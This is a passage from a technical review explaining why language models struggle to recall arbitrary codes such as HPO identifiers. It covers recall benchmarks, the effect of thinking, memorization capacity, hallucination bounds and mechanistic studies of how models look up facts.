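| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The smallest models had not stored most of the facts, while the strongest had stored nearly all of them. Most of the strongest models' remaining errors were failures to recall facts they had stored.

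The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A model needed only one success out of two to pass the encoding test, with a long passage to help it, but four out of four to pass the recall test. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could answer the direct questions for 82.9%, the reverse ones for 74%, and both for only about 65%. Someone who only wanted the bassist's name would therefore have seen fewer failures than the table suggests, though GPT-5 still failed the direct questions for about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

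Rare and popular facts differed more in recall than in encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Without thinking, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that models got rare facts wrong because they had never stored them. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that page views only approximate how often a fact occurs in training text.

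Wording made no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons, unlike in the experiments with invented facts. One likely reason is that the models had already seen the Wikipedia facts worded differently on other websites. They have not seen most HPO codes in such varied wording.

The study cannot show whether dates and codes follow the same pattern as names. The researchers sorted the answers into types, including dates, numbers and identifiers, but didn't report scores for each type. Their "identifier" category also covers names and aliases. Numbers had to match only to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so 124,000 was acceptable where the reference was "120k". That tolerance is sensible for a count of citations but not for a code, which has to match exactly.

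### How thinking helps recall

Thinking let models recall many facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of these facts, compared with at most 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. It helped most where recall was weakest, adding 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones for Gemini 3 Pro.

This is surprising, because answering a question about who played bass in a band takes no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by testing models whose thinking they could switch on and off, and found two effects.

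One benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation. In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This text contains no information, but it raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Each added token gives the network another pass through its layers before it answers. Past a certain length, more filler made the results worse.

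In one example from the paper, the model was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking, although its thinking contained no useful facts. It also answered 2018 with the long filler text, but not with a single "Let me think." One question proves little, particularly when the wrong answer was only a year off, but it shows that a model can get a number wrong even when it is able to produce the right one.

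The other effect comes from recalling related facts. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but succeeded after listing the kings in order. The researchers collected such facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length.

False facts had the opposite effect. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

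*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason as well as they can about factual questions by default, though they need no special instruction to do so in mathematics or programming. Further training improved their reasoning on factual questions.

It is unclear how much of this applies to HPO codes. Extra computation might help a model recall any stored fact, but it can't retrieve a code the model never stored. Recalling related facts may help less, since the codes are arbitrary. Recalling the codes of neighbouring terms might help, as the list of kings did, but a model that invents those codes could end up further from the right one.

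### Whether the codes are there at all

The evidence suggests that small models haven't stored most HPO codes, so the Wikipedia results aren't enough to conclude that a model has probably stored the code for ataxia and only needs help recalling it. That may be true for common codes.

Before they trained Llama 3.1 8B, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi looked for codes that the model had stored but did not normally give. They asked for each of the 800 codes 50 times, sampling tokens randomly, and counted a code as "latent knowledge" if it appeared even once. Luck can explain few such hits, since 50 random guesses among the roughly 6,500 real codes that start with 000 would include the right one less than 1% of the time. The paper's learning curves imply that only about 60 codes met this test, so the model never produced roughly nine in ten of the codes.

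The sample was also favourable because it left out terms without annotations, about 40% of the ontology. Gemma 3 4B, which is somewhat smaller than this Llama model, had encoded 43% of the Wikipedia facts, and the somewhat larger Gemma 3 12B had encoded 64%. The figures from the two tests are only loosely comparable, because a long passage is a much stronger hint than a bare question.

The model seemed to have partly stored the codes for the 60 or so terms with latent knowledge. It learned these codes after about 3 rounds of training on average, compared with 11 for the others.

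A model can still have stored an answer that it fails to produce in 50 attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right, and compared it with methods that used only the model's output probabilities. They scored each method by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. By this measure, the classifier found on average 40% more knowledge than the best of the other methods.

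For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list, and for 9% of the questions the classifier ranked it above all the wrong ones. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but the classifier ranked that answer first.

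Some of the codes that Llama failed to produce could be hidden in the same way. But the classifier picked out the right answer for only about one in six of the questions that the model had never answered correctly. Those questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which all have meaningful names, and the study did not test codes. It is easier to recognise "Volvo Buses" as the maker of a Volvo than to recognise 0001251 as the code for ataxia.

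The results for Wikipedia facts and for codes are therefore compatible. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, and it states its facts in prose, next to the names that people later ask about. Many HPO codes rarely appear in a sentence with their names. The large models in Calderon and colleagues' study may have stored more of these codes than Llama 3.1 8B had, but their success with Wikipedia facts doesn't show that they did.

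Almost every HPO code appears next to its name at least once online, because the ontology publishes its full list of terms. The near-total failure on terms without annotations therefore means that either the training text left out such lists, the codes appeared too few times for the models to store them, or the models stored them in a form that a question does not retrieve. A version of Calderon and colleagues' encoding test could help distinguish these cases by giving a model a passage from the ontology that stops just before a code. The entries would have to be shuffled first, because in a list sorted by code, HP:0001251 comes straight after HP:0001250, and a model could get it right by adding one.

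## Why arbitrary codes cannot be inferred

Even if a model never stored a particular gist-level fact, related facts can often narrow down the possible answers, sometimes to a single one. Suppose no training document mentioned whether people with ataxia have trouble carrying a full cup of coffee. A model that has learned that ataxia impairs coordination, and that carrying a full cup takes coordination, can still answer yes.

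Related facts help much less with HP:0001251, the code for ataxia. They may help a little, because the ontology's numbers are not perfectly random. Seizure, ataxia and tremor are all neurological signs, and their codes end in 1250, 1251 and 1337. A model that had learned this pattern might narrow the code to a hundred candidates, but a guess among them would still be wrong 99 times in 100.

### Gene symbols and numeric codes

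Pericharla and colleagues compared identifiers that resemble names with identifiers that don't. They used HPO codes, GO codes for parts of cells, and gene symbols, which the models had to match with the names of the corresponding proteins. They tested three models in both directions and counted only exact matches as correct.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein name to gene symbol | 73.7% | 88.9% | 95.3% |
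| Gene symbol to protein name | 22.8% | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| GO term to code | 2.4% | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| GO code to term | 0.5% | 7.2% | 18.4% |
| HPO term to code | 0.4% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| HPO code to term | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o's score for GO codes in this test is twice what Hier and colleagues found, probably because the test covered only 1,839 of their 4,023 terms. About the same number of terms have annotations.

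Gene symbols and HPO codes both have to be exact, yet GPT-4o got 95.3% of the symbols right and only 8.8% of the codes, so the need for exactness can't be the whole explanation. Trouble with writing digits can't fully explain the errors either, because GPT-4o did even worse when it was given the HPO code and had to write an ordinary medical phrase. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that going from code to name is harder because papers usually print the name before the code, and models learn to predict text forwards. For proteins, another reason may be that their names are long and often have several forms, of which the test accepted only one.

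The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on 200 pairs from each vocabulary, using a separate copy of the model for each vocabulary and direction. To include both common and rare identifiers, they ranked the identifiers by how many PubMed Central papers contained them, divided the ranking into twenty equal groups and drew ten pairs from each. They wrote five prompts for each pair and trained each copy for 20 rounds. They then tested each copy on its 200 pairs and on the rest of the vocabulary.

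| Task | Trained pairs: newly right | Other pairs: newly right | Other pairs: newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein name to gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 48.0% | 13.9% | 6.0% |
| GO term to code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GO code to term | 33.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| HPO term to code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| HPO code to term | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The GO result is the clearest evidence that arbitrary codes have to be learned one at a time. The model learned 77% of the codes it practised, but on the other codes it lost more right answers than it gained. Knowing that the nucleus is GO:0005634 doesn't help anyone work out that the cytosol is GO:0005829.

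With gene symbols, practice on 200 pairs improved the answers for other pairs, but by less than the headline figure of 13.9% suggests, because the model also forgot some pairs. The net gain was about 8 points from symbol to protein and 2 points from protein to symbol.

The model learned hardly any of the HPO codes it was trained on, but in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study the same model learned most of 800 HPO codes with the same number of training rounds and prompts. This may be because Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi left out terms without annotations or used different training settings.

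Pericharla and colleagues also tested whether names and symbols resemble each other inside the model. They ran each name and each identifier through Llama 3.1 8B, averaged the vectors from its last layer, and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A protein name had an average similarity of 0.54 to its own gene symbol and 0.48 to the other symbols. The gap is small, and shared spelling could account for some of it, since "tumor protein p53" and TP53 both contain "53". But shared spelling would also help a model guess the symbol. For HPO and GO, the right code was no closer to a term than the wrong ones.

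The main weakness of the comparison is that gene symbols are far more common in text. In the samples of 200, the average gene symbol appeared in roughly 1,900 papers, the average GO code in 17 and the average HPO code in one. The sampling balanced common and rare identifiers within each vocabulary, but it could not remove this difference between vocabularies. GPT-4o may therefore get more gene symbols right simply because they appeared more often in its training data.

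The extra training doesn't remove this problem. The "other pairs" weren't used in that training, but many of them were probably in Llama's original training text. The extra training may have helped Llama recall symbols it had already stored, which is the explanation Pericharla and colleagues favour. A cleaner test would use invented proteins, with some symbols that resemble the names and others that don't, each shown equally often.

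Frequency does not seem to fully explain which gene symbols the model gets right. In the sample, the symbols it got right appeared in 2,063 papers on average and those it got wrong in 1,362, a small difference given how widely the counts varied.

### How much information a code contains

If a model can't infer a code, it has to store it, and information theory gives the cost. Picking one item from M equally likely candidates takes log₂ M bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. For the 18,988 codes in the HPO:

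log₂ 18,988 ≈ 14.2 bits per code

18,988 × 14.2 ≈ 270,000 bits for the whole list

That is about 34 kilobytes, assuming the model already knows which numbers are in use. If it had to learn all seven digits from scratch, it would need at most 23.3 bits per code, or around 440,000 bits in total.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a transformer can memorize by training small models on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. The details were random, so the models could not infer them and had to memorize them to answer correctly. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a gender, which together contain 47.6 bits of information. The birth date accounts for 16 of these bits and the city for fewer than 8, so an HPO code contains a little less information than a date and almost twice as much as a city.

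When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. After some training on questions about other people, they could usually answer questions about the facts too. The researchers repeated the experiment with attributes called "ID 1", "ID 2" and so on, whose values were random strings, and the models again stored at least 2 bits per parameter over a wide range of string lengths. Random strings are therefore no harder to store, bit for bit, than cities and employers, as long as they appear often enough in training.

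Other estimates vary. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of tokens and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the likely range, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with a different set-up and got only about 0.8. Even at that rate, Llama 3.1 8B could hold 6.4 billion bits, 24,000 times the size of the HPO list, so lack of space cannot explain why models fail on this one list. This calculation assumes that results from much smaller models apply to larger ones, but they would have to be too high by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion.

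### Competition from everything else

The HPO is one of many lists, and the model has to store everything else it learns in the same weights. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, that capacity is roughly one bit per 500 tokens. Storing one HPO code uses the capacity available for about 7,000 tokens.

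Wikidata is a public database with about 15 billion facts. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model would need around 1,000 billion parameters to memorize all of them, even with 100 passes through the data. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could memorize less than 1% of Wikidata, even if it learned nothing else.

Under these conditions, training favours whatever improves predictions most often. Knowing the code for ataxia reduces prediction error by about 14 bits each time the code appears, but the code is rare, whereas knowing that ataxia affects movement helps with thousands of different sentences. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized specific passages until they reached capacity. With more text than they could hold, they memorized fewer specifics and relied more on general patterns.

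A fact that follows from others needs no extra space in principle, but *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* found that models stored such redundant facts inefficiently. Related knowledge can help a model answer a question without reducing the space needed to memorize the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that the amount a model stores depends on repetition as well as model size. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, their models stored about 1 bit per parameter, half as much. These figures measure how much a model can store in total, not how many exposures it needs to learn a single fact, so a large model with spare room may need fewer. Still, most HPO codes probably appear far fewer than 100 times in training data.

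In another experiment, closer to ordinary training, they still showed the models each useful fact 100 times but filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million. Capacity for the useful facts fell by up to a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, it came within a factor of 1.3 of the capacity reached after 100 exposures without the added biographies.

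The filler's constant novelty seems to have slowed the learning of the useful facts. The filler took up little space in the models, because the average person in it appeared less than once and the models learned practically nothing about them. When the filler repeated the same 1,000 people, the models learned the useful facts as well as before. Capacity also fell by only a factor of 2 when every useful passage began with a special marker, like the name of a reliable website.

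Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial number of a random product as an example of web content that isn't worth learning. An HPO code in a paper's supplementary table is similar: nothing before it predicts it, and it may not appear again for billions of tokens. Their experiments used fictional people and models with at most half a billion parameters, so the factor of 20 shouldn't be applied to GPT-4o. But the experiments show how a model with plenty of spare capacity can fail to learn a short list.

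### Codes that the model has never seen

More space or training doesn't help a model produce a code that its training text doesn't contain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how often a model must write something false about facts missing from its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that are asked questions and can reply "I don't know".

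Birthdays are a standard example. Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty are about ten famous people, with eight statements each, and the other twenty are about twenty people who appear once each. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who appear only once, here 20%. A classic result in statistics, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new, which is also about 20%.

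Now suppose that a model produces text with the same statistics as its source. About 20% of its birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can't infer these dates, so it will get 364 out of 365 of them wrong. Its overall error rate will then be about 20%, even if it remembers every birthday in its training text perfectly. Singletons are used here to estimate how many facts are missing, and the model may still get the singletons themselves right.

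Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, |E| is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the bound is

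0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0145 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ.

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% wrong. Some calibrated model can provably keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. With a million examples, the bound falls to 7.7%, and with ten thousand it is below zero and therefore uninformative.

The proof uses the model to classify a mixture of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen falsehoods, by labeling a statement "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate is at least about twice this classifier's, minus small corrections. No classifier can tell the true date from the false ones for birthdays that never appeared in training, so a calibrated model must make errors when it writes such dates.

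Calibration here concerns only the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The sum of their probabilities should equal their share of real text, and δ is the difference between the two. If δ were not zero, multiplying all of these probabilities by a constant would improve the model's predictions, so ordinary training tends to push δ towards zero.

The bound also depends on several assumptions, which fit HPO codes and real chatbots to different degrees.

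| Assumption | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| The right answer is equally likely to be any candidate, whatever the answers to other questions | Fairly well. No two HPO terms share a code, and related terms sometimes have nearby numbers |
| There is one way to write each answer | Well, if the prompt fixes the format |
| The training text contains only true statements | Poorly, but false statements would add errors |
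| Training examples are independent, and users' questions follow the same distribution | Poorly. Web text contains many copies, and users may ask about rarer things |
| The model is calibrated | Often for models that have only learned to predict text, less so for chatbots |

### What the bound leaves out

The bound's most important limit is that it assumes calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a fixed database and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. That program is badly calibrated in their sense, so it doesn't contradict the bound. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore explains why errors arise in the first stage of training, but it doesn't show that a finished chatbot has to give a false code. Kalai and colleagues say such answers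 persist because tests reward guessing.

The bound also doesn't require errors about facts that the training text contains. Kalai and Vempala discuss references to published papers, which models were already notorious for inventing. They see no statistical reason for a model to make up a paper's details, because those details usually appear in several places, such as indexes and the authors' websites. They suggest limited model capacity as one alternative explanation. Likewise, if the training text included several copies of the published list of HPO codes, the theorem would allow a model to get every code right.

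The theorem is also weak for a single small vocabulary. If the training text contained as many HPO codes as PubMed Central does, N would be about 21,000 and the third term of the bound would be about 0.65. Even if every code were a singleton, the bound would guarantee an error rate of only about 35%, far below GPT-4o's 91%.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate should have approached 100% for a perfectly calibrated model, but miscalibration also rose with the share of singletons, so the result is consistent with the bound. Miao and Kearns warn that the exact relationship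 varied a lot between models.

Miao and Kearns then trained small transformers on invented biographies, repeating a few of the examples several times to make the models worse calibrated. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Doing the same with two versions of GPT-2 made them hallucinate more, though repeating examples at the start of training reduced their false statements by 8–10%.

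In the T5-small experiment, repetition left accuracy on direct questions, such as when a given person was born, roughly unchanged. The model became more likely to write about people whose facts it had already learned well, but it did not learn many more facts. This helps when the prompt leaves the subject open, but not when a user asks for a specific code, such as the one for ataxia.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the real cause of hallucination. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training text is large enough, which might suggest that more data could eliminate it. Kalai and Vempala avoided this by adding an assumption about how probable unseen statements are. Without that assumption, Das and Srivastava prove that hallucination depends on "innovation", the probability that a model writes statements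 that were not in its training data. A model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, however badly calibrated it is.

Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They also point out that the framework has no notion of meaning, because a "fact" is simply any statement that the source of the training text could produce. The assumption of equal likelihood is unrealistic for descriptions. An unseen statement that people with ataxia may spill their coffee is much more likely to be true than one that they can't see red, and what a model has learned about ataxia can distinguish the two. The assumption is nearly right for codes, because knowledge of ataxia does little to make one unseen pairing of condition and code more likely than another.

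## How a fact is looked up inside the model

Even if the code for ataxia appeared in the training text often enough for the model to store it, the model still has to retrieve it when a user asks, from the same weights that hold everything else it has learned. Since 2022, researchers have pieced together how this works for simple facts, mostly by experimenting on small models that complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (the right next word is "Seattle"). The Space Needle is the subject of this fact, and "is in downtown" expresses the relation.

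In outline, recall goes like this:

1. Attention combines the tokens of the subject's name at the last of them.
2. The MLP layers add attributes of the subject, such as its city, to the vector at that position.
3. Information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer.
4. Attention in later layers uses the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the subject's vector.

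### Adding attributes to the subject

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact. They ran the model on 1,000 statements in three ways. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one vector from the normal run, at one position and one layer. If this made the right answer more likely again, that vector must have carried useful information about the fact.

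The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring only an MLP layer's output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's output recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by editing the weights of one MLP layer, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This result is weaker evidence for their account than it seems, because ordinary extra training of a single layer achieved 99.6%. Other researchers have since changed facts by editing layers far from where this kind of tracing places them, so a successful edit does not prove that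 the fact was stored in the edited layer.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the subject's vector contains. At each layer of GPT-2 XL, they converted the vector into a ranking of tokens, as the model does after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

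If the subject comes before the relation, as in the Space Needle sentence, the model adds these attributes before it has read which one is needed. A code would therefore have to be among the attributes the name alone brings up, along with everything else the model has learned about the subject.

### Moving the answer to the end of the prompt

Geva and colleagues tested when information moves from the subject to the last position in the prompt by stopping that position from attending to particular earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject's attributes do.

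In 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top token was the model's answer. In the subject's vector, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. MLP layers also added a vector with the answer as its top token in 31% of the prompts.

Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results describe how recall works when it succeeds and may not apply when it fails.

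### How the relation selects an attribute

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that the selection is sometimes very simple. For a relation r, such as "plays the instrument", they approximated everything the model does between the subject's vector s and its answer with one formula:

answer vector ≈ βW_r s + b_r.

The matrix W_r and the vector b_r are the same for every subject, and β is a scaling factor. The researchers estimated W_r and b_r from eight examples and checked whether the formula predicted the same next token as the full model for other subjects. The predictions matched for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations they tested.

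GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear formula matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

The formula can also reveal facts the model has available but does not write. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the same fact. The model's top answer was right 2% of the time, while applying the formula to the subject's vector gave the right answer 54% of the time.

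Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 3 7B, a newer open model, in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026). The table shows how often the formula agreed with the model for some of the relations they tested. Dividing the number of subjects by the average number of subjects per answer gives the approximate number of different answers.

| Relation | Different answers | Agreement with the model |
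|---|---|---|
| Sport that an athlete plays | 5 | 95% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 92% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% |
| Country of a landmark | 90 | 80% |
| Headquarters of a company | 160 | 54% |
| Currency of a country | 23 | 40% |
| Person's father | Over 900 | 7% |
| Chief executive of a company | 300 | 5% |

A relation isn't necessarily hard just because each subject has a different answer. Capitals scored well even though every country has its own, but that score comes from fewer than ten test items. Relations with hundreds of different answers scored worst, but the number of answers doesn't explain the low score for currencies.

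Rohweder and colleagues found that the prominence of the answer better predicts how well the formula works. To measure prominence, they looked at which tokens each subject's vector makes likely after the neutral words "is known for", with no mention of the relation. The higher the model's answer ranked, the better the formula worked, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. When they had the model write freely about each subject, it mentioned the right country for 96% of cities but the right father for only 11% of people.

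An HPO code would probably be even less prominent, since general descriptions of ataxia rarely include it. But this research measures whether a simple formula can imitate the model, not whether the model is right. GPT-J correctly named 69 chief executives, which shows that a model can recall a fact that the formula misses.

### Adding up partial evidence

Attention in each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined what individual heads contribute in the language model Pythia-2.8b. Every head adds to the same running vector, so researchers can work out which tokens each head's addition makes more likely.

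For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads read mainly from the subject (the Colosseum) and raise the scores of its attributes, such as Italy and Rome. Others read mainly from the relation ("is in the country of") and raise the scores of countries in general, such as Italy and Spain. Some heads do both, and the MLP layers at the end of the prompt also raise the scores of countries in general. Italy scores highest because both the subject and the relation add to its score.

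Individual parts of the model are often poor at looking up a fact. One kind of attention head favours "basketball" after Michael Jordan's name even when the prompt is about his country. The heads that read from the relation favour much the same countries whatever the subject, although preliminary results suggest that this is less true of larger models.

If a model looks up codes in the same way, the relation helps much less. The words "HPO code" can favour the right format, but the subject (ataxia) alone would have to supply the digits that distinguish its code from those of other signs. Chughtai and colleagues did not test this, since their small, hand-written set of prompts covered facts such as sports, countries and capitals.

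### Differences between families of models

Most of the early experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts for each model.

In tests that added noise to the subject and then restored single components, early MLP layers recovered the most in nearly all the GPT and Llama models, as in Meng and colleagues' work. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also recovered a lot, sometimes more than the MLP layers.

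A second experiment seemed to contradict this. The researchers restored the subject's vector but left one component noisy, to see how much of the recovery depended on that component. They chose the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Recovery lost without attention | Recovery lost without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
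| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the MLP layers mattered far more than attention even in Qwen. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. When they switched off five consecutive layers instead, early attention was important in most Qwen models, but also in Llama 3.2 3B.

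The evidence therefore supports MLP layers as one place where models look up facts, but not as the only one. The division of this work varies between models. The largest model compared had 14 billion parameters, so the division could be different again in today's flagship models.

### Interference between stored facts

An MLP layer can connect a subject to its attributes because a matrix can work as a memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies Meng and colleagues' editing method to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The paper explains that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory, which maps a set of keys to their values. For facts, the key is a vector representing the subject, and the value is a vector representing the attribute.

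The simplest memory of this kind stores each fact by adding the product of its value v and its key k to a matrix W, with a strength a:

W = a₁v₁k₁ᵀ + a₂v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by the key of the subject in question, k_q, retrieves the value. If all keys have length 1, the output is

W k_q = a_q v_q + Σ aᵢ (kᵢ · k_q) vᵢ, summed over all the other facts.

The first term is the value the query should return. The rest is interference: every other stored value adds to the output in proportion to its strength and to the similarity between its key and the query key, kᵢ · k_q. This similarity is 1 for identical keys and 0 for unrelated ones.

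As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has stored facts about a village and a famous town nearby. The village's facts have a strength of 0.3 because the village is rare in the training text, while the town's have a strength of 1. The similarity between their keys is 0.4. A user asks about the village:

| Question | Support from the village's own fact | Support from the town's fact | Answer |
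|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | 0.3 for the shared country | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for the same country | The right country, with 0.7 |
| What is its postcode? | 0.3 for the village's postcode | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for the town's postcode | The town's postcode, by 0.4 to 0.3 |

The memory stores the village's country and postcode equally well, but interference reinforces the correct country and makes the postcode come out wrong. The model would get the country right even if it had stored nothing about the village, because the town is in the same country, which would still come out with a value of 0.4.

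The advantage depends on similar things having the same attribute. If the village lay just across a border from the town, the model would give the wrong country too. Similar medical signs often belong to the same specialty and affect the same part of the body, but each has its own HPO code.

Interference doesn't always produce the wrong code. Suppose the village had five neighbours instead of one, each with a strength of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, so that each contributed 0.1. Together they would add 0.5 to the country they share with the village, but only 0.1 to each of their five different postcodes. The village's own postcode would still score highest, at 0.3. The model is most likely to get a code wrong when a single neighbour is both very similar and much better known.

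Real networks can learn to cancel interference. Meng and colleagues describe a better memory, whose matrix W minimizes the total squared error between its outputs and the right values. If it stores only two keys and they point in different directions, it can return both postcodes exactly, however similar the keys are. Errors remain if training stops too early, or if the keys outnumber the dimensions and the values don't follow a pattern that a matrix can reproduce.

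Stopping training too early is a particular problem for rare facts. If W starts at zero, one small training step on the squared error produces exactly the simple memory above, with each fact's strength proportional to how often it appeared. Later steps reduce the interference, but a rare fact contributes little to them. This derivation covers a single matrix, while a language model has many nonlinear layers, so it shows how interference could arise but doesn't prove that interference explains any particular wrong code.

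Meng and colleagues had to deal with interference when they edited facts. To insert a new value v* for the key k*, they changed the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where Λ is proportional to the difference between v* and the old output. The matrix C records which directions are common among the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ aims the change at what is distinctive about k*, so that it disturbs other subjects as little as possible.

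Similar names seem to produce overlapping keys. When Rohweder and colleagues examined OLMo's associations with the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top associations included "machining" and "CNC", the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools.

### Storing the answers in the subject's vector

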